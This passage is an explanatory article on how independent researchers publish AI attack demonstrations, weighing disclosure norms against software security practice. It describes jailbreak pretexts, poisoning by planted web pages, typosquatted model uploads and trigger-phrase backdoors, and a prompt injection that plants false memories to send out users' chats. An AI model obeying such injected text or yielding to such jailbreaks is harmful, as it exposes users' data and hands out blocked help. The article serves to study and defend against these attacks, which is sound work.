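# Norms for publishing AI attack demonstrations by amateurs and independent researchers

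## What is an AI attack demonstration, and who publishes them?

An AI attack demonstration publicly shows that someone can make an AI system do something its developer tried to prevent. The usual target is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies, universities and government institutes publish some of these demonstrations, but many others come from independent researchers, who test AI systems without review by an employer or institution and without an access agreement with the developer. They post on social media, in chat groups and in code repositories, and there are no settled rules for what they should release, to whom or when. Independent researchers who do this work unpaid are amateurs.

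A developer can use a published attack to repair a flaw, but a criminal can also use it to exploit the flaw. How much each gains depends on the kind of attack and how much detail is published.

### Safeguards and the attacks on them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) describes two common layers. After a model has learned the statistical patterns of language, its developer trains it further to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Separate filters may then flag dangerous content. The training makes the model tend to refuse, but it can still comply when a request takes a form the developer did not foresee.

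A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, describes a harmless example in which a chatbot gave one interviewee instructions for raising the dead once the interviewee asked for a poem. A narrow jailbreak works on a few prohibited requests, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them, including far more serious ones.

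Poisoning means planting false or harmful material in training data, model files or web pages so that AI systems absorb it. For example, someone could publish a few web pages about a spoon-balancing championship in a village that does not exist, and some weeks later a chatbot might name the champion to anyone who asks. Poisoning can also install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Inie and colleagues note that in some language models the trigger can be just a particular sentence structure. Unlike a jailbreak in a private chat, a poisoning demonstration on the open web can mislead people who never learn that the false pages were an experiment.

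An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to cause an effect, and exploits of AI products target the software built around a model. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material that the system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) explains that this works because an application combines its developer's instructions with untrusted input, and both are text, so the input can override the instructions. A harmless example is HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest in which entrants nearly always had the same goal, to make a model print a fixed message saying it had been hacked. Printing the message proves that an outsider controls the output.

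Attacks on real products can do more harm. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues had explained prompt injection to somebody with a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. That person tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of beheadings. The interviewee saw little harm in a rude answer that only the attacker reads, but a good deal in an attack whose output reaches other people. The risk is greater still with products that can act on a user's behalf. In a 2024 survey of British chatbot users, Grosse and Ebert found that 72 of 601 people who used chatbots at work both fed them material that somebody else had written and gave them access to other programs, such as email or a calendar. An injection needs roughly that combination to do damage outside the chat window.

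### How much a release gives away

A finding can go out at five levels of detail. The table applies them to the necromancy jailbreak.

| Level of release | In the example | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A post states that a jailbreak for the chatbot exists | A warning and a person to contact, but nothing to repair yet | Knowledge that a search will pay off |
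| Redacted outputs | A screenshot of the answer with the ritual blacked out | Evidence that the claim is true, and a sense of how serious the failure is | A hint about which topics are open |
| General technique | The remark that verse gets past the refusal | A class of inputs to test and train against, which other developers can use too | A starting point that still takes trial and error |
| Exact prompt or code | The full wording | A precise test case and the means for a quick block | A working attack that takes no skill, until the block arrives |
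| Automated tool | A program that writes and tries variants | Mass testing of every new version | Attacks in volume, with fresh variants after each block |

These are levels of *public* release. A finder can privately send the developer the exact prompt and tell everyone else only that a flaw exists. Withholding the details from the public doesn't hurt that developer, but it may hurt others, because a flaw in one model often turns up in similar ones.

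A general description of a jailbreak technique is closer to a working attack than a similar description of most software flaws would be. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which 92 people of varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. Participants without computing training succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. So a one-line description of a technique may be enough for a patient beginner to write a working prompt. A screenshot gives away much less if the finder has blacked out both the request and the answer.

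Exact prompts also go out of date quickly. People in the interview study saw attacks stop working from week to week as developers updated their models, and specific techniques went out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. The underlying weakness has lasted much longer. *What Victims Take Away* still treats it as unsolved in October 2026, although one interviewee, after seeing a new model resist the classic injection, had wondered whether prompt injection lasted only from early to late 2022. A full prompt is therefore most dangerous in its first days, while a general technique is less convenient for an attacker but can stay useful for years.

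### Who publishes, and where

Screenshots of jailbreaks spread on Twitter (now X) and Reddit as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Inie and colleagues found that public accounts of failures appeared within hours whenever a big company released a new model. A handful of very active users kept collections of prompts, which the model developers consulted. One member of this small circle estimated that it had perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, who passed ideas around in group chats much as improvising actors do.

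Early in 2023 Alex Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Fortune (2023) described a community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors around such efforts, and Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers within months. The site published the exact prompts. Liu and other researchers later took 78 of them and found that they consistently got past ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios, according to the literature review by Inie and colleagues.

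Much of the conversation has since moved to Discord servers and Slack groups, while GitHub, the main public host for program code, holds prompt collections and testing tools. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum in December 2025 under a rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. It also reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, had found that X's new terms of service, due to take effect in January 2026, explicitly forbade jailbreaking. Such bans probably move the activity more than they reduce it. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers work by Open Measures, a threat-intelligence organization, which found jailbreaking mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, with criminals using each platform for a different part of their work.

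Freelance bug hunters work alongside hobbyists and earn some or all of their living from bug bounties, the payments that companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited 405 people to attack a new set of safeguards, the application form asked whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bounty hunters. Most had some experience and a fair number were full-time, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Other independents write preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them. They don't need an institution to do so. Kathrin Grosse, first author of the British survey, signs it as an independent researcher. Journalists report the findings to a wider public, as Fortune did with Jailbreak Chat, and some run their own tests.

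Academics follow this output closely. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is an interview study of people who build datasets for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They commonly said they entered the field because they had seen users get around safeguards and share the conversations online. One team later collected forum discussions as research data.

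### Why they do it

Inie and colleagues still provide the fullest account of motives. They began interviewing in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and by the end of January had held 28 video interviews totaling 1,603 minutes. They first approached the people most active in discussing and demonstrating attacks online, then asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees worked for Microsoft, Google and several universities, among other places, and one handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some attacked models for a living, so not everyone in the sample was independent. The sample is also heavily male, and of the twelve people approached who were not men, four agreed to talk.

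The authors used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They asked open questions and invited interviewees to attack a model live on a shared screen. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 transcript passages, then merged the tags into 16 categories. They stopped after interviewing 28 people because further interviews were adding little.

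From this, the paper defines the activity by five traits. People do it to look for limits, without malice, by hand, collectively, and with what the paper calls an "alchemist mindset", mixing ingredients without knowing why some combinations work. The paper also sorts what people tried into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Amateurs typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

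Most interviewees (meaning more than 14) carried out attacks simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Curiosity was the other main motive, and one person described losing an hour or two to a question that had just occurred to them. Many also acted out of worry. One wanted the public, and the head of OpenAI in particular, to see that safeguards fail immediately against a clever opponent. Another publicized prompt injection so that developers would know which applications they should not build at all. Outside rewards also mattered. A joke prompt brought one interviewee an audience of 100,000, and another hoped for a job offer. A public record of successful attacks serves as a résumé for people without a university post or company affiliation, so they have a reason to show more of an attack than a warning would need.

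The finding that these people mean no harm is partly built into the study, because the researchers recruited among those who share their attacks openly and made open sharing part of the definition. They also concede that participants would be unlikely to disclose illegal activity. One interviewee joined the research team and helped code the transcripts. The study is good evidence on why people publish attacks openly, but it provides almost no evidence about those who attack models quietly for gain. The two groups may start out in the same places. *What Victims Take Away*, drawing on criminology, notes that one path into criminal hacking runs through gaming communities, where young people meet like-minded peers and learn from free material.

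Later work gives rough figures for the wider population. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and whether the person had then tried to get the refused output anyway. Just over a quarter had tried, 114 of them once and 117 several times. Three motives were almost equally common: 129 people were exploring the system's limits, 121 were amusing themselves, and 120 wanted a specific piece of information, including one who was writing a book with a gory scene. The survey did not check whether the attempts worked, and Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of them.

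The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were rarely motivated by wanting a particular answer. That makes sense, since someone who only wants the answer has no reason to post the method. People who publish attacks are a small and unusual subset of those who try them, and neither study measures how small.

### What independents lack

A university researcher who plans a study involving people normally needs approval from an ethics board. The British survey had such approval even though its first author is unaffiliated (the second works at a university in Winterthur). An amateur who finds a jailbreak has no board to ask. This is a real loss but easy to overstate, because these boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and many would never consider whether strangers might misuse the published result. Amateurs probably lose more by not having a supervisor, a co-author or a press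 office to read the text before it goes out.

Amateurs and independent researchers also have less legal protection. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarized a proposal by 34 authors on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems. The summary distinguishes a developer's own staff, contracted evaluators, and third parties with no contract. Third parties work under the ordinary terms of service, which may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of these clauses can prohibit honest testing. The proposal therefore calls for safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within stated rules.

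Independent researchers also often don't know whom to tell about a flaw. Longpre and Appel write that many companies offered only a general email address, with no proper way to report anonymously or track the fix. Companies that included AI systems in their bug bounties often paid only for security flaws, which excludes jailbreaks that produce dangerous advice. Longpre called the result "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Some jailbreakers post their methods on X, some tell only one company about a flaw that affects many, and some keep quiet because they fear a ban or prosecution. Public demonstrations are therefore a skewed sample that leaves out the work of more cautious researchers.

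Contracted evaluators can test a model before its release, when a flaw endangers nobody. Independent researchers also usually have to wait until the public gets access, so any flaw they find is already in a product people are using, and each day they stay silent or publicize it has consequences.

Some organizers have tried to close these gaps by inviting amateurs to take part. Anthropic's test of its safeguards included self-declared beginners. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024 for a pilot program of NIST, the US standards agency. Any US resident aged eighteen or over could enroll to attack the safeguards of three language models, and 457 people did. Such events give amateurs permission and somebody to report to, but only for the systems included and only while the event lasts. Someone who finds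 a flaw in another product a week later still has to choose between emailing a report and posting it publicly.

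## How do independent researchers release their findings in practice?

Independent researchers release their findings in different ways. Some people who find jailbreaks post the full prompt on the day a model comes out, while others announce only that a technique exists. People who demonstrate poisoning often have to plant something false in a public place to show that it works. Most people who find exploits in AI products tell the company first and publish after the problem is fixed. These practices differ largely because companies can respond to each kind of report in different ways.

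### Jailbreaks

Pliny the Liberator routinely publishes the full text of jailbreak prompts in L1B3RT4S, a public GitHub repository sorted by developer. Pliny also posts new prompts on X, often within hours of a model's release. A related repository holds system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Developers usually learn of an attack when the public does.

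In May 2024, Pliny used OpenAI's tool for customizing ChatGPT to build and publicly release a jailbroken version called GODMODE GPT. OpenAI took it down within hours for violating its policies. This ended access to one chatbot, but making the underlying model harder to jailbreak is separate, slower work. Pliny went on to publish jailbreaks for later models. Developers sometimes dispute that a jailbreak occurred. In June 2026, Pliny posted screenshots and an alleged system prompt from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

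On July 24, 2026, Pliny departed from this routine by announcing a technique said to work on all models but withholding it. The stated reason was a fear that releasing it would bring "more model bans", though Pliny doubted that the release would be dangerous. This reason was unusual, because people who withhold an attack normally worry about what criminals will do with it. A worry like Pliny's, about how the authorities or the companies will react, can keep people from publishing even attacks they think are harmless.

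The announcement doesn't reveal the technique, so readers can't test whether it works on "all models", which is about the strongest claim a jailbreaker can make. Pliny's record makes the claim more believable than it would be from a stranger. But Pliny has often used a different prompt for each model, so that record is only weak evidence that one technique breaks them all.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) makes a more conventional case for withholding in *ADVERSA*, a single-author preprint produced without institutional funding or computing resources. Owiredu-Ashley trained an open model from Meta to write jailbreak attempts, then used it against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The special attacker was necessary because ordinary models tend to refuse to write attacks. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests.

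Each target received five harmful requests, including one for a phishing email impersonating a bank, each in a separate conversation of up to ten rounds. The same three commercial models also acted as judges, scoring every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help). A conversation counted as a jailbreak once the median score reached 4. Four of the 15 conversations were jailbreaks, three of them in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that one conversation per request and model is too few to rank the models. The original plan was to run 6,000 conversations, but that cost too much.

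Owiredu-Ashley released the code, the conversation logs, the scores and the judges' reasoning, but held back the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five requests. Other researchers can ask for them. Owiredu-Ashley argues that the exact wording could help attackers without adding much to the research. None of the three companies heard about the results before publication. In Owiredu-Ashley's view, the successful attacks revealed "no novel technical vulnerability" because they used familiar pretexts, such as an academic or professional purpose.

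That is a weak reason for not writing to the companies. A company can know that academic pretexts sometimes work without knowing that one particular wording gets complete help from its current model on the first attempt. The finder could have sent that wording in one email, and the company could have used it as a test case. A company with thousands of similar prompts might have gained little from a few more, but it is better placed than the finder to judge that.

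The preprint withholds its old prompts, but Owiredu-Ashley lists the trained attacker model among the published items. Anyone who can run the model can generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones protects less than it appears to. However, the model produced a jailbreak in only about a quarter of the conversations, and in longer early trials it drifted off task after some 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. The experiment also ran it on four expensive data-center chips, which puts it out of reach of a casual user, though not of a serious criminal group.

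Some researchers go through an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws between the people who find them and the companies that can fix them, and in 2025 it handled several jailbreaks. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported in January 2025 that David Kuszmar had found a ChatGPT jailbreak but could not reach OpenAI directly. He thought the material too sensitive for the outside firm that ran OpenAI's bug bounty, and he got no help from the FBI or the US cybersecurity agency. He then went to CERT/CC, which reached OpenAI.

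The result was CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a public note that describes the technique in general terms and calls it "Time Bandit". In a statement to CERT/CC, quoted by SC Media, OpenAI thanked the center for disclosing the findings and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust.

Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two techniques that worked on several companies' services. Kuszmar had reported the first and Jacob Liddle the second. An intermediary is especially useful when a technique affects several companies, because emailing one company doesn't protect the others' customers. According to CERT/CC, several of the affected companies made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks.

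It is hard to know how long such changes last. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relays a complaint from a security researcher who worked with CERT staff and in July described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, the researcher retried one of them, a jailbreak called Inception (also the name of the first technique in the April 2025 note). The researcher says that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude, and that Anthropic did not answer the reports. This account is one side of a dispute and rests on the researcher's own testing. If it is accurate, a researcher who had published the full prompts after Anthropic marked the report "resolved" would have released a working attack.

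### Poisoning

A jailbreaker can post a redacted screenshot and keep the rest private. A poisoning attack is harder to contain because the poisoned file or page is the evidence, and it is often somewhere strangers will come across it.

In July 2023, the French startup Mithril Security ran an early and much-discussed demonstration called PoisonGPT. It changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who had first set foot on the Moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. Mithril used an editing method already published by academics, which alters a single association and leaves the rest of the model almost untouched. The edited and original versions differed by only 0.1 percentage points in accuracy on a standard test of how models handle toxic language, so a user who ran that test would not have noticed the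 change.

Mithril then uploaded the file to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real organization's name. Mithril's article explained the edit and the fake name, and withheld very little. Hugging Face later disabled the copy. Mithril was developing a product to certify where a model comes from, so the demonstration also advertised the company.

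The actual danger was small, because few people would have believed an old, modest model about the Moon landing over everything else they knew. But a takedown doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, and someone who mistyped the name couldn't have known that the file was an experiment. Mithril could have made its main point, that an edited model passes ordinary tests, by publishing the file under its own name with a warning. The false name also showed how easily one organization can impersonate another, but it put strangers at risk.

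Another kind of poisoning requires only a web page. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes on an article for his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a nonexistent South Dakota championship. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

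The chatbots had searched the web, found Germain's page on a subject nobody else had written about, and repeated its contents. He had not changed any model, so this kind of poisoning should fade once the page disappears or other pages contradict it. He limited the harm by choosing a trivial subject, getting permission from the real reporters he included, and revealing the hoax himself. His article made the method public, but it also described marketers who were already getting chatbots to repeat their claims about health products and clinics, so the people who stood to gain most from the method would have learned little from it.

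A less careful version of the experiment could do lasting damage because the web has no separate area for tests. Search engines index the false page, other sites copy it, and a company that gathers web text for training may pick up one of the copies months later. The author can delete the original but can't remove the copies. A false dose for a real medicine would spread the same way as the hot-dog ranking, and some of the people who read it would act on it.

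Getting false material into a model's training is harder than getting a chatbot to find it in a search, but it takes fewer documents than one might expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text. That would put large models out of an individual's reach, because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents,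 but not reliably with 100.

The arithmetic shows why this matters to outsiders. In the standard setup, the smallest model trained on roughly 12 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and the largest on about 260 billion. The 250 documents came to some 420,000 tokens:

- for the smallest model, 420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% of the training text
- for the largest model, 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

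So the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold and the attack still worked. One person can put 250 pages online in a weekend.

It is less certain that those pages would have any effect. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple and fairly harmless behavior. They don't know whether the same number of documents would work on much larger models or for more harmful behaviors, such as a backdoor that switches off safeguards. An outsider also needs a developer to collect the pages and keep them after filtering, and may wait months for a new model to learn whether the attack worked. Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result might encourage attackers but judged that it would help defenders more. An attacker has to plant the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

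Souly and colleagues could run the whole experiment on their own models, without leaving anything false on the public web. An amateur can't pay to train 72 models, and the cheapest place to try a poisoning attack is the real internet, so the people least able to contain a test have the strongest reason to run it in public. An amateur could instead take a small open model and train it a little further on poisoned examples in private. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker needed about ten hours of training on a single data-center chip, which a determined individual could probably afford. But this would not show whether the products people use every day would repeat a lie, which is what Germain wanted to know.

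### Exploits

The release of exploits in AI products comes closest to ordinary practice in software security, where the finder reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the details come out afterwards. The fullest example is from August 2025, when Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog *Embrace The Red*, published nearly one report a day under the title "Month of AI Bugs". Most of the reports were about AI programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. Many of the attacks began with a prompt injection and ended with the assistant, for instance, sending out private data or running commands on the user's computer.

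Rehberger had told the companies beforehand, and what he published depended partly on how they had responded. Microsoft heard about a serious flaw in Copilot at the end of June and fixed it in its August security update, and he published his full account after that. Cognition, the maker of Devin, received his report in April, and he published after more than 120 days without confirmation of a fix. The company behind Windsurf, another assistant, acknowledged a report in late May and then stopped answering. Copilot users could install the update before or soon after they read about the attack, but Devin users had no update to install when they received the warning and the description of the attack together. Software researchers accept that risk to users because a company with no deadline can delay a fix indefinitely.

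Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI followed a similar course, but much faster. In *Hacking OpenAI*, published in September 2026, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob described how they took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach the company's internal code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. Its researchers are therefore not independent in every sense, but they were outside OpenAI and had to decide for themselves what to publish.

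The attack combined two flaws. One was in an image-processing library used by OpenAI's help forum, which runs on software from a company called Discourse. The other was a mistake in the way OpenAI's login system connected the forum to its other services. Nobody had to deceive a language model, although the team did use one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to find the flaw in the library. The events ran as follows, in Hacktron's account:

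| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25, 05:00–06:00 | The team gains control of the forum |
| July 25, 08:00–10:00 | It reports the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty |
| July 25, 13:30–15:30 | It enters employee accounts, leaves a harmless proposed change in OpenAI's code, alerts acquaintances at the company and stops testing |
| July 25, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix on its side |
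| July 25 | The team reports the forum flaw to Discourse |
| July 27–28 | Discourse has a fix ready, then publishes a security notice |
| September 1 | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |
| September 13 | Hacktron publishes its account |

OpenAI fixed its part of the vulnerability in only about 14 hours. The public learned the details 50 days after the first report, when both companies had finished their repairs, which is a good outcome by the usual standards of software security. Hacktron removed the link to the proposed code change at OpenAI's request.

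The team's testing is more open to question than its handling of publication. It entered the employee accounts after it had filed its first report. rootxharsh and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the practical impact and took care not to learn anything sensitive. A harmless entry in the company's own code does make that impact hard to ignore. But OpenAI, commenting on the bounty, said that its program explicitly excluded the forum and that the payment was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for the actions against Discourse.

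Even a 50-day wait did not protect everyone. Discourse had updated the forums it hosts, but people who run their own copy had to rebuild it, and Hacktron warned them in its post. The image library is also used in a lot of other software. Its developers had changed the faulty code the year before but hadn't labeled the change as a security fix, so Discourse was still using a version without it. Hacktron has since found the library in products from Slack, Meta and GitHub, among others. When many companies share a component, whoever finds a flaw in it has to decide when enough of them have fixed it.

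Despite these complications, coordinated disclosure suits such flaws much better than it suits jailbreaks. OpenAI and Discourse each controlled what needed fixing, and could fix it within days and say when they had done so. After that, the published details were of little use against anyone who had updated. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has no single owner, and training a model to resist it makes the model less likely to comply but doesn't rule it out. With such flaws, it is also easier to agree on what happened. Anthropic and Pliny could disagree over whether the Fable 5 screenshots showed a jailbreak, but there was no disputing that an outsider had proposed a change in OpenAI's private code.

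Prompt injection lies somewhere between the two. In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a malicious web page could plant false long-term memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a safety issue and not a security flaw. The next month he submitted a proof of concept in which the planted memory made the app send everything the user typed, and every answer, to a server he controlled. OpenAI then blocked the route the data took out of the app, but a web page could still plant false memories when Rehberger published in September.

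## What has software security learned about disclosing flaws?

Rehberger and Hacktron followed coordinated disclosure, a compromise between keeping flaws secret and publishing everything at once. Software researchers established this practice after years of argument.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program released by a graduate student, disabled a sizable part of the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by setting up CERT/CC, the intermediary that later handled Kuszmar's jailbreaks. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), CERT/CC takes in reports, gets the affected companies to produce fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so that no single company can bury a finding.

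In its early years, however, CERT/CC set no public deadline, and people who found flaws complained that companies left their reports unanswered for months. Some turned to full disclosure, which means publishing all the details immediately, even if no fix exists. From 1993, many posted to a mailing list called Bugtraq. They argued that criminals might already know about a flaw, in which case keeping it secret only stopped users from protecting themselves. They also argued that companies worked faster when their customers could read about the problem. Companies replied that publishing an exploit let far more attackers use a flaw than had previously known about it. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote that year's worms.

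Under the compromise, the finder keeps quiet about the flaw during an embargo, and the company knows that the details will come out when it ends. Without a deadline, the company could put off a fix forever. In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing 45 days after the first report, even if no fix exists. It may move the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the repair requires changing a technical standard.

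### One case from report to publication

The disclosure of a flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, followed the usual order in July 2026. A researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber had found a way for someone without an account to run commands on a WordPress site. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes the flaw as the first critical one of its kind in WordPress's core in nearly a decade.

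A person who finds a flaw normally begins by reporting it privately, with enough detail for the developers to reproduce it. The developers acknowledge the report, confirm the flaw and start on a fix, and the two sides agree on when to go public. The process can break down after the acknowledgment, as it did in one of Rehberger's cases with the company behind Windsurf. WordPress, by contrast, released corrected versions of three branches of its software on Friday, July 17.

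Searchlight Cyber published an advisory the same day, with emergency measures for site owners who couldn't update immediately and a tool for checking whether a site was exposed. It had warned its paying customers two days earlier. The firm held back the full account of the attack to give everyone else the weekend to install the update.

Searchlight had hoped for a quiet weekend, but Wordfence recorded the first probing that looked like an attack at 23:29 UTC on the day the fix came out. Searchlight released its account only after other people had compared the old code with the new and published their own exploits. Millions of sites were vulnerable when the fix was released, although WordPress updates many sites automatically.

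A software fix reveals much about the flaw because attackers can study the new code, so an embargo protects people mainly until the fix is released. This is less of a problem for chatbots, because a developer blocks a jailbreak by changing a model on its own servers, leaving attackers no new code to study and users nothing to install. Downloadable models are harder to fix than ordinary software because the developer cannot update the copies people already have.

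### How long should a company get?

Since 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has given vendors 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. It has revised the policy several times, mostly because a fix doesn't protect people until they install it.

Project Zero first revised its policy after a dispute over flaws it had published in Apple and Microsoft products when the 90 days ran out, before either company had finished its repairs. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that the team then added a 14-day grace period for any company that had already scheduled a fix within that time. In 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days by default, even when a company finished early. It hoped companies would fix flaws faster and more thoroughly and more users would install the fixes, and it reported that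 companies were by then fixing 97.7% of its findings within the deadline, according to Security Magazine.

In 2021 Google's Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing a flaw's technical details, to give users time to install it, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes. If a company fixes a flaw on day 90, the deadline, the details come out on day 120. If it has fixed nothing by then, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, when customers have no update to install. For flaws that attackers are already using, the company has only seven days instead of 90.

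Project Zero began a trial of its latest change, called Reporting Transparency, on July 29, 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publishes the name of the company or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The trial keeps the existing deadlines and also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding them (Willis, 2025). Project Zero aims to shorten the delay between a repair in a shared component and its arrival in the products that use it, the kind of delay that let Hacktron into OpenAI's help forum.

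Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about early notice. It puts pressure on the company and alerts others who depend on the product, but it also tells attackers where to look. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reported that the change should have no effect on exploitation, since the notice contains no technical detail. That expectation was reasonable in mid-2025, when a skilled attacker still needed a lot of time to search a large product for an unspecified flaw, but it looks less reliable after PHP2Shell.

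An amateur who copies the 90-day rule used by Google's Project Zero shouldn't expect the same results. Companies know that Project Zero will publish on schedule and that the press will notice. Even Rehberger, who is well known among security researchers, could not get Devin's maker to confirm a fix.

### Bug bounties and the price of silence

Bug bounties gave finders a reason other than reputation to report privately. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, started one in 1995, and they spread widely after 2010, when companies such as HackerOne began running them for others. The sponsor publishes which products people may test, which methods it forbids and how much it pays for flaws of each severity. Staff try to reproduce each reported flaw and decide whether it qualifies. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

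These programs gave outsiders an address for reporting flaws and permission to test within limits. They also let the sponsor decide which flaws count, as OpenAI did when it paid Hacktron only for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

Many bounties also come with an NDA, a contract that forbids the finder from publishing. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program and now advises companies on handling flaw reports, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment isn't guaranteed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote Moussouris, also cite legal scholars who have documented how these contracts weaken the norms of coordinated disclosure. An NDA can last indefinitely and may cover even flaws that the company has already fixed or declined to fix, whereas an embargo lasts a few months, during which the finder can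 still warn other affected companies privately.

Companies have reasons for these contracts. A finder who publishes early can expose every customer to attack, and a contract gives the company more assurance than a stranger's promise. Testers sometimes find customers' private data, which they should never publish. Some users take months to install an update, so describing a flaw publicly soon after the fix can still hurt them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is a serious danger, but they argue that current contracts go well beyond addressing it and protect companies' reputations more than public safety.

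Their argument is strong for flaws that no longer work, where silence protects few users and hides how long the company took to fix the flaw. It is weaker for full technical details, which can stay dangerous on machines that nobody updates. A contract could forbid publishing those details but still let the finder disclose that the flaw existed and when the company fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this for AI companies' bounties, some of which have strict non-disclosure agreements.

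A finder who has signed no agreement can stop cooperating with a company, as one independent researcher did in 2026 by publicly releasing six flaws in Microsoft's products after a dispute with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat the episode as a warning of what happens when companies make legal threats or go back on commitments made in good faith, but that is the researcher's side of the dispute. Whoever was at fault, the release put Microsoft's customers at risk, and they had no part in the dispute. The threat to publish is a finder's main leverage over a company, and someone acting in anger can use it as easily as someone whose reports have gone unanswered.

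### The flood of AI-written reports

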